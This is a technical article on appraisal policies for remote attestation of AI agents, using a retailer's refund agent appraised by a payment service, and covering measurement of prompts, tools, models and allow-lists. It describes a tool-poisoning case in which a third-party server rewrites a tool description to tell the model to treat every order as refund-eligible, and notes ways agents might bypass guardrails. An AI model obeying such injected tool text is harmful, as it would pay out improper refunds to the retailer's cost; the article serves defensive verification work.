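# Appraisal policies for AI agents whose prompts, tools and model versions keep changing

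## How attestation decisions are made, and what changes in an agent

In remote attestation, one party checks what software another party's machine runs before relying on that machine. The machine produces signed statements about its software, and the checking party compares them with approved values it already holds. Typical uses are admitting a laptop to a company network or releasing confidential data to a remote server. In these uses, the software checked is mostly firmware, a boot loader and an operating system.

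An AI agent, a program that lets a language model take actions through tools, is harder to approve in this way. Its behaviour depends largely on text and settings that its operator can edit in minutes, so whoever relies on the agent has to keep deciding which versions are acceptable. The running example is a retailer's agent that handles refund requests, which a payment service appraises before giving it a credential.

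### Roles and policies

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines the roles and the messages that pass between them, and leaves data formats to other documents.

The attester is the machine being examined. It produces evidence, a set of signed claims about what is running. Many of these claims are measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of components. A hash is a short value that changes if any byte of the component changes. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which typically come from the component's manufacturer, and issues an attestation result, a signed verdict that usually holds for a limited time. The relying party acts on the verdict. In the example, the retailer's machine is the attester, and the payment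 service is the relying party and also runs its own verifier, which the architecture allows.

Evidence is of little use if the software being examined can write it. Conventional machines therefore take measurements in layers, with code in read-only memory measuring the boot loader before starting it, and the boot loader then measuring the kernel. Measurements can also be taken in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates memory and execution in hardware that can measure and report the contents. The manufacturer may add an endorsement, a signed statement that the device can be trusted to produce honest evidence. An endorsement does not determine which devices to admit. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker.

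Two policies govern the decision. The verifier's owner writes the appraisal policy for evidence, which can require that a claim equal a reference value, fall within a range, belong to a set, or agree with another claim. The relying party's owner writes the appraisal policy for attestation results, which determines what action to take on the verdict. The available actions depend on what the verdict contains. If it is just a yes or no, the payment service can only issue or refuse the credential. If it also names the prompt and the model, the service could issue a credential with a lower refund limit to an agent whose prompt it trusts less. By default, the service refuses the credential if it doesn't receive a satisfactory result.

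An attestation result can reach a relying party in two ways. In the architecture's background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester gets the result first, may keep a copy, and presents it to one relying party after another. The passport model avoids repeated appraisals, but a stored result reflects the policy in force when the verifier signed it. If the verifier's owner tightens the policy an hour later, a passing result issued under the old policy remains valid until it expires.

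### What a nonce proves

To prevent the replay of old but genuine evidence, the verifier sends the attester a nonce, an unpredictable number generated for one exchange. The attester includes the nonce in the evidence it signs. If the nonce comes back under a valid signature, this shows that the attester signed the evidence after the verifier generated the nonce.

Birkholz and colleagues describe the date established by a nonce as rough, because it applies to the claims as a whole and does not distinguish when a value was created from when the machine collected it. For example, a machine might hash a prompt at start-up, store the hash, and sign it six hours later together with a new nonce. The signer is then responsible for making sure the stored hash still matches the prompt in use.

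A nonce also does not show that a version is the latest one. A machine running a prompt that the retailer replaced last month can sign a new nonce, and its evidence will be fresh and true. The verifier will reject that evidence only if the policy excludes the old prompt.

The same architecture describes two alternatives to nonces. Signed timestamps need a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs have no such internal clock. Epoch identifiers are sent periodically to both sides by a distributor, so the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate number for each exchange. All of these methods leave a gap, because the machine or the policy may change immediately after the signature. The policy's expiry threshold sets the longest gap the verifier will tolerate. An hour is a short gap for a component that changes only at a reboot, but an operator can replace a system prompt between two customer requests.

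### The parts of an agent deployment

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. For the purposes of an appraisal policy, that arrangement breaks down into five parts:

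- the model, which is either a file of weights that the operator holds and can hash, or a hosted service that the operator knows only by a version name
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of any customer's message
- the tool list, with each tool's name, its description in ordinary language and the format of its arguments
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words
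- the code that runs the loop.

In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity for AI agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) class a model as stable until someone retrains it, while the configuration around it (prompt, persona and tool permissions) may last only for a session or a task. They also place most identity-related vulnerabilities at the configuration level, where an attacker can tamper with a prompt or misuse a tool without changing the model.

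The system prompt can be a small share of what the model reads. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran almost every stable release of five coding agents in a fresh container and intercepted the first request each sent to its model. In the latest Claude Code request, the system prompt took up 9,517 of 74,078 characters, while the definitions of 20 tools took up 57,346. One tool description was longer than all the instruction text and included a rule on when the model may use that tool. A policy that fixed the system prompt and ignored the tools would have covered about an eighth of this request. The share taken up by tools varies a good deal between agents. It was under a fifth in Gemini CLI's latest request, and would be different again for a refund agent with a handful of tools. The captured text also contained values such as the current date, so a plain hash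 of the whole request would change daily even if nobody edited anything.

Changing an agent's model can also change its prompt. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name. OpenAI's Codex receives a separate prompt for each model from a server. Its prompt for GPT-5.2 contained a rule against committing code that was missing from the prompt for GPT-5.5. An operator who approved only the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 would also have lost that rule.

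### How often the parts change

The best counts are for coding agents, whose makers publish every release. The figures below come from the census by Paixão and colleagues, which ends on 25 August 2026. The monthly averages are approximate.

| Agent (maker) | Stable releases | First release | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (Anomaly) | 930 | June 2025 | 65 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 494 | February 2025 | 27 |
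| Gemini CLI (Google) | 192 | June 2025 | 13 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 175 | April 2025 | 11 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 120 | July 2025 | 9 |

Every release changes the program's hash. The text sent to the model changes less often. After the researchers masked dates and version stamps, 544 of 1,867 release-to-release updates (29%) changed an instruction or a tool definition. A policy tied to the program's hash would therefore have required more than three times as many decisions as one tied to the text.

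The other releases may still need appraisal. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the model held constant. The share of tasks solved fluctuated around 30.5% with no clear trend, average tool calls per task ranged from 6.9 to 14.3, and token use rose by more than 70%. These figures reflect each release as a whole, including its prompts, but they show how much an agent's behavior can change while the model name stays the same.

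Edits to the text come in bursts. In each of the five agents, five to ten releases accounted for half of all the characters changed, and a typical edit touched 2% of the request or less. Any edit changes the hash, whatever its size, so a corrected comma and a rewritten page both produce an unknown value. Some large changes are short-lived. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later.

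People who approve such changes often get little explanation. Paixão and colleagues traced the revisions for the four agents with public source code to 496 pull requests and stand-alone commits, 48% of which gave a reason for changing the text itself. Of the 24 that changed rules on permissions or hard-to-reverse operations and gave any reason, two mentioned safety. An earlier study, *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), found that 21.9% of commits that changed a prompt mentioned the change in the commit message, usually in terms as general as "Update prompts".

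That earlier study also suggests that prompt revision is not always constant. It began with 1,568 popular repositories that contained prompts and found usable prompt changes in only 243 of them by August 2024. Developers more often revise the instruction files for coding agents that they keep alongside their source code. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers edited between 59% and 67% of these files in more than one commit. The median gap between edits was about a day for Codex and Claude Code files and nearly three days for GitHub Copilot files. These gaps reflect busy periods and are little guide to files that nobody edits again, but 92 of 100 sampled commits added, altered or removed an actual instruction.

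Prompts for finished consumer products change more slowly. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, used an archive of the system prompts that Anthropic published from July 2024 to May 2026. It holds 12 dated releases for the Sonnet models and 9 for the Opus models, so the average gap is a couple of months or a little longer. Each update added and removed a combined total of about 1,300 to 1,400 words, in documents of around 3,000 words. The published prompts may be only part of what runs. Leaked versions of five of them were on average 6.6 times as long, mostly because of extra material on tools, although nobody has verified that the leaks are complete or accurate.

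Tools raise a further difficulty because someone else may control their text. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a third party's server supplies the tool list on request. If that party rewrites a tool's description, the agent's input changes without any action by the retailer. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the public MCP registry held 72,606 published versions of 21,643 servers in August 2026, and that none of those records contained the tool definitions.

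Estimates of how fast tools change depend on what is measured. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, and three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. These figures are only partly reassuring, because the model doesn't read the registry's short blurbs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which compared the tools themselves across versions, reports that 32.5% of the initial tools had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1% deprecated. This second measurement is more relevant to an appraisal policy, and it would help a retailer to know whether the servers it depends on change often.

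Sampling settings and model versions are less well documented. Paixão and colleagues left generation settings out of their comparison, and an operator can change a setting such as temperature, which is a single number, without a release. A model version lasts until the retirement date its provider sets.

When a manufacturer issues a firmware image, the owner installs it and the machine measures it at the next start. Update intervals vary too much between manufacturers for a single ratio of agent changes to firmware changes to be meaningful. The manufacturer typically supplies the reference values with the update, whereas an agent's verifier needs current values from the model provider, the author of the loop code, the operators of the tool servers and the retailer, who each change their own part on their own schedule.

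### The refund agent's configuration

The retailer rolls out changes gradually, so several versions of each part are live at once. At appraisal, 3 model versions, 4 prompts, 6 tool lists and 2 sampling settings are in legitimate use. The payment service needs a policy that admits these and refuses everything else.

The retailer numbers its prompts. Prompt 11 lacks an instruction to confirm large refunds before paying them, and prompt 12 adds it. A machine running either prompt can return valid evidence over a fresh nonce. The two prompts have different hashes, but a verifier can't tell from the hashes alone which prompt contains the instruction.

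## What the evidence must show before a policy can judge it

An appraisal policy is a set of tests on the evidence. If the evidence contains no value for the refund agent's prompt, the payment service cannot write a policy that refuses prompt 11. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which parts of the agent the machine measures, when it measures them, and whether each part gets its own value.

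### One combined hash or a claim for each part

The simplest evidence is a single hash of the whole deployment, and some TEE hardware already produces one. AMD's SEV-SNP technology runs an entire virtual machine inside a TEE, and the processor builds up a launch digest (LD) from the machine's memory pages as they load. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, part of the documentation for a confidential-computing product, gives the step for each page as:

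LD := Hash(LD || page || page metadata)

The final value depends on every page and the order in which the pages are loaded. A verifier can only check whether it matches a value already on file. If it doesn't, the verifier can't tell whether someone rewrote the prompt, replaced the model or installed a security fix.

With separate claims, the evidence contains a value for each of the agent's five parts. The payment service can then require an approved prompt while accepting any of the three model versions in use, and when it refuses an agent, it can see which part was unknown. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes claims of this kind in EAT, a standard format for signed attestation claims. Each model inside an agent has its own nested set of claims, which the model's owner may sign separately, and a lead verifier can pass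 each set to a specialist verifier. If one set fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless the deployment's policy explicitly permits partial trust.

Separate claims make it easier to approve a combination that nobody has tested. If the prompt depends on the model, as in OpenCode, a policy that checks the two independently would accept one model running with a prompt written for another. A list of combined hashes from tested deployments excludes that pairing automatically, but it needs an entry for every combination. A policy over separate claims excludes it only if the policy's author thinks to include that condition. Separate claims also disclose more. Messous and colleagues warn that a detailed enough set can identify a private model even when the operator has concealed its name.

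An operator can get most of the benefit of both designs. Suppose the five parts have hashes h1 to h5. The machine signs D = Hash(h1 || h2 || h3 || h4 || h5) and sends the five hashes with it. The verifier recomputes D and, if it matches the signed value, can test each hash on its own. With 32-byte hashes, this adds 160 bytes to the message. A configuration manifest applies the same idea to a structured document, so the hardware has to report only the manifest's hash while the verifier reads the individual entries. The measured code must also check that the parts it loads are the ones in the manifest, because otherwise the hash shows only which manifest the machine received.

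Hashes work well for text and weights files but poorly for numbers. A verifier can't tell from the hash of a temperature setting whether the temperature is below 0.3. If the measured code reports the number itself, a policy can test it against a limit.

### Measuring at launch, at loading and at each request

A launch measurement describes the machine as it started. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) point out that it misses changes made after boot, such as an additional container or a modified workload. If an agent fetches its model and tools after starting, a launch measurement may cover little of what matters to the payment service. Measuring everything again for every request would catch much of what the launch measurement misses, but hashing a large weights file takes time.

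*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) addresses this overhead with Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Omega uses differential attestation, in which each new report adds measurements only for what is new and reuses the rest.

Before any agent runs, the processor measures a small trusted monitor as the machine's initial state. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the kernel component, and each step produces a measurement that must match a reference value before the boot continues. Omega also obtains evidence from the graphics processor that will run the model. A user who connects for the first time sends a nonce and receives a hardware-signed report containing the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's evidence and a hash of a public key. After checking the report, the user sets up an encrypted channel with that key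 and does not have to repeat this procedure.

When someone first calls an agent, Omega fetches its code, model, data and policy from a registry, measures them and keeps the results in protected memory. After the agent handles the request, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with the stored ones and a new nonce in a report that the user can verify.

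| What Omega attests | When it has to measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Start-up and first connection | 8.3 s |
| Model | First use | 15.6 s |
| Agent | First use | 1.6 s |
| Input and output | Every request | about 0.2 s |

Repeating all four steps for each request would take about 25.7 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds when Omega reuses the earlier results. The researchers averaged these times over 100 runs, without trusted boot, on a prototype that lacked Omega's hardware isolation between privilege levels. They also used Tamarin, a tool for formal proofs about security protocols, to prove that a report which passes verification came from a genuine Omega instance, assuming the hardware evidence and the connection to the registry are sound.

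Bodea and colleagues assume that a component continues to behave according to its stored measurement, and they do not try to defend against later compromise. They also list prompts among the parts the system must measure before trusting, but in their example program the instructions are strings inside the agent's code. A verifier would treat an agent with an edited prompt as unknown and could not distinguish the edit from a change to the program. This is the problem of the combined hash on a smaller scale.

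### Binding a configuration at launch

Operators often start many different workloads from the same virtual machine image. The image's hash is then identical for the refund agent and for any other agent on that platform, and the configuration that distinguishes them has to enter the evidence separately. The *Initdata Specification* defines a way to do this for data that comes from an untrusted host. As Edgeless Systems and slides from the FOSDEM open-source conference describe the process, it works as follows:

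1. The operator writes a configuration document and computes its hash.
2. The host starts the virtual machine and places the hash in a field reserved for this purpose, HOSTDATA on AMD processors or MRCONFIGID on Intel's.
3. The processor includes the field in the signed evidence without interpreting it.
4. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the document it received and checks that the result matches the field.
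5. The verifier compares the field with its reference value.

The verifier can't skip the last step, because a dishonest host could supply a different document with that document's hash, and the check inside the virtual machine would still succeed. The verifier also needs the image's hash, because the image contains the software that performs the internal check.

A sample initdata document from Red Hat contains service addresses, certificates and a policy for the software inside the virtual machine. A retailer could add a manifest of the agent's prompt, tools and settings. The reference value needs care because the document's author can choose among three hash lengths, while the hardware field has a fixed width of 32 bytes on AMD and 48 on Intel. A Red Hat issue report describes instructions that mixed two hash functions and referred to registers the hardware did not have, causing initdata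 checking to fail.

Binding at launch suits a configuration that lasts as long as the virtual machine. If the prompt is in the document, every edit means starting a new machine, and Bodea and colleagues measured about 18 seconds for a confidential virtual machine to boot. The FOSDEM slides mention an alternative, runtime registers, which software can extend with new measurements after launch. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that such a register's final value depends on the exact sequence of components loaded. Two machines that both run prompt 12 would therefore have different register values if only one had loaded prompt 11 earlier. The verifier would need a log of the individual measurements to see that both machines now run the same prompt.

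Where the operator keeps the prompt also matters. According to the documentation for Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, its policy checks don't cover the integrity of any storage volume except a container's root volume. The documentation specifically mentions ConfigMaps, the files Kubernetes uses to supply settings to a program. A prompt in a ConfigMap is easy to edit, and an edit would leave the evidence unchanged.

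### What the WhatsApp audit found

A security audit of a large deployed system shows how configuration can go unmeasured. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs language models on users' messages inside TEEs, for instance to summarise unread chats, and is meant to keep the messages hidden even from WhatsApp's owner, Meta. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing it before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues from that review, 8 of them high-severity.

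Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes one high-severity issue in which the system took its measurement before loading configuration files that contained environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start, and some can make a program load additional code. An insider at Meta could therefore have changed what ran inside the TEE, and the evidence would still have passed. A stricter policy would not have helped, because every value it could test was correct.

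In a second, similar issue, the measurement left out the tables that the host gives a virtual machine at startup to describe the available hardware. The host could have supplied false tables that gave a fake device access to protected memory. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates both issues as high severity.

Meta fixed these two issues in different ways. It added a bootloader that checks the hardware tables as part of the measured boot, so tampering with them now changes the measurement and a verifier can detect it. The system still accepts environment variables from outside, but it restricts the permitted characters and rejects variables known to be dangerous. A verifier can't inspect those values, so it relies on the measured code to filter them, which is reasonable if the filter is complete.

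A further high-severity finding was that the language-model servers did not verify the evidence from their graphics processors. Meta's white paper on the system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), describes such a check. The virtual machine compares the graphics processor's signed report with values from the manufacturer and shuts down if they differ. Here too, the remote verifier checks the graphics processor indirectly, by confirming that the comparison code is running.

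The audit also lists, as a low-severity finding, digests of private artifacts that did not preserve file structure. If a program joins the contents of several files and hashes the result, different arrangements of files can produce the same hash. A combined hash should therefore cover each file's name and length as well as its contents.

By the end of the review, Meta had fully resolved six of the eight high-severity issues and partly resolved the other two. It resolved the three issues that had kept researchers from listing every published image, including the one on file structure. One audit can't show how common such faults are. But an agent that reads its prompt from a database after start-up treats that prompt the way WhatsApp treated its configuration files, and its operator has the same choice between measuring the prompt and restricting what it can do.

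### The dispute over measuring prompts

One position is that evidence should cover a small core that seldom changes and leave out the prompt. The release histories of coding agents give this some support, since each edit to a measured prompt produces a value that someone must approve. Confidentiality is another reason to leave the prompt out. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, argue that developers can't be expected to open their agents to public audit, because system prompts are proprietary.

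Their system therefore measures a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs, responses or tool calls. The developer places a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures the wrapper. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, including its prompt, as a secret input that the hardware does not measure. For each response, the wrapper obtains signed evidence containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the response. Anyone can compute the expected measurement from the published source code and compare it with the one in the evidence.

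Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They modified the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the evidence in 100 and the response in 100, and verification caught every change. Running inside the TEE made guardrail checks and responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing the evidence took about a tenth of a second. These results show that a developer can't falsely claim to run a guardrail, but not that the guardrail is effective. In the same experiments, the content-safety guardrail recognised only 54% of unsafe content. Because its code is public, a malicious developer can also look for harmful responses that it will let through. The researchers say that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

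An unmeasured agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE may also be able to bypass the guardrail's screening. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the part loaded later to prompt text that the machine can't execute.

The opposing position is that the prompt largely determines what an agent does, so evidence that omits it leaves out what the relying party most needs to know. Bodea and colleagues take this view and require a system to measure prompts before those prompts influence an agent. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries, reports that the internet company Cloudflare keeps public logs for the service, which include hashes of the service's language-model prompts. This shows that an operator can account for prompts in production, although a summarising feature run by one company is an easier case than a retailer's agent with several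 live prompts.

The confidentiality argument is weaker than it seems, because a hash does not disclose the text. However, someone who can guess a short or standard prompt can hash the guess and compare. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) notes this risk for model inputs with few possible values. More seriously, the payment service must still read the prompt, or rely on someone who has, to learn whether it requires confirmation of large refunds.

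The evidence the payment service needs about the refund agent depends on where the retailer puts the rule. If the measured guardrail blocks any large refund without a confirmation, the service can accept either prompt, at least as far as that rule is concerned. If the rule is only in prompt 12, evidence about the guardrail alone is the same for both prompts, so the service needs a claim about the prompt.

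### Two cases that test both positions

Suppose prompt 12 includes the current date. A policy that lists the hash of yesterday's finished text will refuse the agent after midnight. Evidence about the guardrail alone avoids this problem because it doesn't cover the prompt.

An operator who measures prompts can hash the template with a placeholder for the date and let measured code fill it in. The inserted value is then an unmeasured input, like WhatsApp's environment variables, so the code should accept only a date. If it accepted any text, someone could insert an instruction without changing the template's hash. A payment service that has the template can also insert the date itself and recompute the hash of the finished text. The date therefore calls for care in how prompts are hashed, but it doesn't weaken the case for measuring them.

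A tool server that rewrites its descriptions after approval is harder to deal with. Suppose the retailer's agent uses an outside server to look up orders, and the server's operator adds a sentence telling the model to treat every order as eligible for a refund. The guardrail's measurement and the hash of the prompt template stay the same. If the machine measured the tool list when it loaded the agent, the stored value still describes the old text.

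Measuring the retailer's prompt does not catch the new instruction, which reaches the model through the tool description. The loop code has to hash the tool list each time it fetches one, then either report the new hash or refuse any list whose hash differs from the approved one. Bodea and colleagues name tool attestation as Omega's protection against poisoned tools, but they do not list tool descriptions among the components in their attestation protocol. A guardrail's own measurement does not reveal the rewritten description either, but a guardrail that screens tool calls may still block an improper refund.

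Even a fresh hash of the description covers only the text. The server can return false order data without changing the description, and no measurement on the retailer's machine will reveal that the data is false.

### Claims in the Internet-Drafts for AI agents

Several Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, propose standard claims for agents. Each draft is valid for six months at most, and none is a standard. The proposal by Messous and colleagues is an individual submission that no working group had adopted. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds agent claims to OAuth, a common system for granting programs access to services. Tsyrulnikov's draft defines a signed receipt for a single model response, and *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) defines claims about a single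 action by an agent.

| Draft | Model | Version | Prompt | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messous and colleagues, revision 01 | Text identifier and hash | No separate claim | None | 27 August 2026 |
| McGuinness, revision 00 | Text identifier | Optional text | None | 5 January 2027 |
| Tsyrulnikov, revision 00 | Text identifier and hash | Text | None | 2 September 2026 |
| Sokolov, revision 05 | None | None | None | 19 February 2027 |

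The revisions by Messous and colleagues and by Tsyrulnikov had expired by early October 2026. An earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) in Agentic AI* (Huang, 2025), concerned claims about what an agent can do. It has also expired, and the Task Force has archived it.

None of the four current or recently expired drafts has a claim for the system prompt. Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools as possible subjects for later work. Their draft includes a hash of an "inference input policy", but by this they mean limits on the context in which an agent may operate. Tsyrulnikov's receipt contains a hash of the whole request, including any system prompt sent as part of it. Because the request also includes the customer's message, the hash would differ for every customer and couldn't serve as a reference value.

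The drafts also lack a release number that a policy could compare as higher or lower. Versions are text, which does not sort reliably, so "v10" comes before "v9" in alphabetical order. Tsyrulnikov's sequence number rises with each receipt, but it counts responses and starts again when the program restarts. Messous and colleagues define a numerical claim for the privacy protection applied during training. A policy could set a limit on that value, but it does not show which release is newer. A payment service that wants to set a minimum version for the refund agent would have to agree on an additional claim with the retailer.

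The drafts also differ on how long a model claim holds. The model claim in McGuinness's draft describes the main model configured for an agent, and it stays valid when the agent sends individual operations to other models. If the operator changes the main model, the issuer must produce fresh evidence before the agent can get more access tokens. The draft does not require this when the prompt changes.

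### Self-reports and platform evidence

Software can sign a false claim. Sokolov's preprint examines this problem in action evidence packages, which are signed records of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The agent's own software writes every field. If the operator has silently replaced the model, a correctly formed record with a valid signature can still name the old one. The signature shows which key signed the record, but not which program used the key.

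Sokolov addresses this by tying the record to evidence from the platform. The machine combines a hash of the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce, then uses its attestation key to sign a statement containing the result and the platform's measurements. In a small experiment, a verifier accepted a correct record, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected a replayed statement and a forged outcome. The experiment used a software emulator instead of a security chip and a substitute value instead of a real model's hash. It therefore shows that the binding works as a protocol, but it did not test the binding's security on real hardware.

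Even with this binding, some fields remain self-reports. Sokolov's draft states that the method doesn't turn a reported action into an independently observed fact. If the refund agent records that a customer confirmed a refund, platform evidence can show which software wrote the record, but not whether the customer confirmed the refund.

McGuinness's draft separates the sources of a claim into three tiers. The agent platform may vouch for its own agents from its internal records, it may include evidence from a TEE, or an independent party may vouch for them. The draft forbids deployments from presenting a platform's own statement as either of the other two. A payment service therefore has to check the source of each claim, because a model name in a token is not a measurement just because the same token also contains hardware evidence.

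Hosted models are the hardest case, since the retailer has no weights file to hash. Messous and colleagues would have the verifier match the model's name against an endorsement from its provider. Jin and colleagues, whose test agent used a hosted model, rely on measured code that specifies which service to call and can authenticate the connection. This is good evidence that the request went to the right provider, but the provider's own statement is still the only evidence of which model answered.

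Sampling settings can be stronger evidence than a hosted model's name if measured code on the retailer's machine sets them. That code can report the temperature it put in the request, although the provider still has to apply it. An auditor can't reproduce a response from the settings alone. Sokolov notes that reproducing one would also require the state of the random number generator and a fixed numerical process, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

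For the refund agent, the retailer can therefore supply a manifest with a hash of the prompt template, a hash of the tool list, the sampling settings as plain numbers, the model's name and a numerical release number. The measured loop code checks each part against the manifest when it loads it, and checks the tool list again at every fetch. The platform evidence includes the manifest's hash. The payment service can then distinguish prompt 11 from prompt 12 and can treat the model's name as the provider's claim.

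## Allow-lists of exact versions

An allow-list is a policy that accepts only the values on it. In exact-match appraisal, the verifier takes a measurement from the evidence and refuses the agent unless the list contains an identical value. The verifier needs no information about what a component does or how far it differs from an approved version.

The verifier rejects anything that isn't on the list, whether an attacker or the retailer's own staff wrote it. The policy is also easy to inspect because the list shows every value the verifier accepts, with no conditions to work through.

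Keylime, an open-source attestation system for servers, works this way. It uses the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as the machine runs or reads them. If a measured file does not match the allow-list, Keylime puts the machine into a failed state, according to *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a page of the project's documentation. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which researchers ran a script that they had left off the list. Keylime detected the script in under a second and then revoked the server's network key. Cutting the server off from its neighbours took about three seconds in all.

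### A deployed list of configurations

*Dstack* (2025) describes a system that runs containers (packaged programs) inside TEEs and keeps the list of permitted versions in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. If the blockchain is public, anyone can read the list. A key management service acts as the verifier and gives an application its keys only if the application's hash is on the list. Similarly, an unlisted refund agent would get no credential from the payment service.

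The cloud company Phala runs dstack commercially. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, each entry is the SHA-256 hash of a configuration document. The document contains the full definition of the application's containers, any start-up script, the names of the environment variables the application may read, and settings such as the amount of swap space. Before hashing it, the software sorts the document's keys alphabetically and writes them in a fixed format, so that two tools given the same settings produce the same hash. When a machine starts, the check runs as follows:

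1. The machine records the hash in one of the processor's runtime registers. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, an independent review, notes that this happens before the machine receives its keys.
2. The processor signs evidence that includes the register, and the key management service checks the signature against Intel's root certificates.
3. The service reads the contract and looks for the configuration's hash on one list and the identifier of the physical machine on another.
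4. If it finds both, it releases the keys.

Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* documents a list of this kind in use. Lit's service, Chipotle, keeps its contract on Base, a public blockchain. Anyone can check whether the contract accepts a given hash, and the blockchain preserves every past addition and removal. The hash alone does not show what an entry approved, so Lit tells readers to look up a deployment date in its release notes and then find the addition made around that date.

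Phala warns that changing any field of the document produces a new hash, which the owner must register before the machine can start. Changing the swap space thus takes the same approval as rewriting the application. This rule would protect a refund agent's prompt if it is part of the container definition, but not if the retailer supplies it as the value of an environment variable, because the fields Phala lists include the variables' names but not their values. A new container image published under an old tag would also need no new approval, since the text of the document would stay the same.

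### Counting entries for the refund agent

If the evidence contains one combined hash, the payment service needs an entry for every combination of the refund agent's 3 model versions, 4 prompts, 6 tool lists and 2 sampling settings:

3 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 144

If the evidence contains a separate claim for each part, the service can keep four short lists:

3 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 15

When the retailer adds a fifth prompt, the new prompt can run with any of the three models, six tool lists and two settings. The combined list grows by 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 entries, and the separate lists grow by one. The same calculation for the other parts gives these figures:

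| Addition | New combined entries | New separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth model version | 48 | 1 |
| A fifth prompt | 36 | 1 |
| A seventh tool list | 24 | 1 |
| A third sampling setting | 72 | 1 |

A new sampling setting may change only one number, but it adds the most entries to the combined list because it can occur with every model, prompt and tool list. The count holds only if all machines run the same loop code. If two versions of the code were in use, the combined list would double to 288 entries, while the separate lists would grow to 17 entries in total, including a fifth list with two entries for the code versions.

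At 32 bytes per hash, the combined list's 144 entries take up only 4,608 bytes, and a short program could generate them all from the 15 approved parts. But a list generated that way would accept exactly what the separate lists accept. The combined list is stricter only if someone tests each combination before adding it, which could take up to 144 tests.

The retailer needs 144 entries only if it rolls out each part independently, so that any combination may be running on some machine. If it ships the parts together in numbered releases and keeps eight releases live, the combined list has eight entries, fewer than the separate lists have together. However, it can then no longer change prompts and tool lists on different schedules.

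### Combinations nobody tested

Suppose the retailer has tested 12 of the 144 combinations. The separate lists accept the other 132 as well.

Some of these could fail in ways that matter to the payment service. For example, prompt 12 might tell the agent to confirm large refunds with a tool that didn't exist when the oldest of the six tool lists was written. The verifier would still accept a machine that runs both, because the prompt and the tool list are on separate allow-lists. The model would then have an instruction it can't carry out, and nobody has checked whether it would refuse the refund, ask the customer to confirm in the chat, or pay without confirmation.

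A gradual rollout can produce this pairing by accident if one machine receives the new prompt before the new tools. A dishonest operator could also choose it, since separate lists let the operator pick whichever of the 144 combinations checks refunds least. Approving a fifth prompt adds one entry to a list but allows 36 more configurations, some of which may combine the prompt with parts its author never saw.

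Whether this is a serious defect depends on how much the parts affect one another. Dstack keeps separate lists for configurations and physical machines, so it accepts any approved configuration on any approved machine. That seems reasonable, because an application shouldn't behave differently on another machine of the same type. But prompts and tools can affect one another, because a prompt often refers to tools by name.

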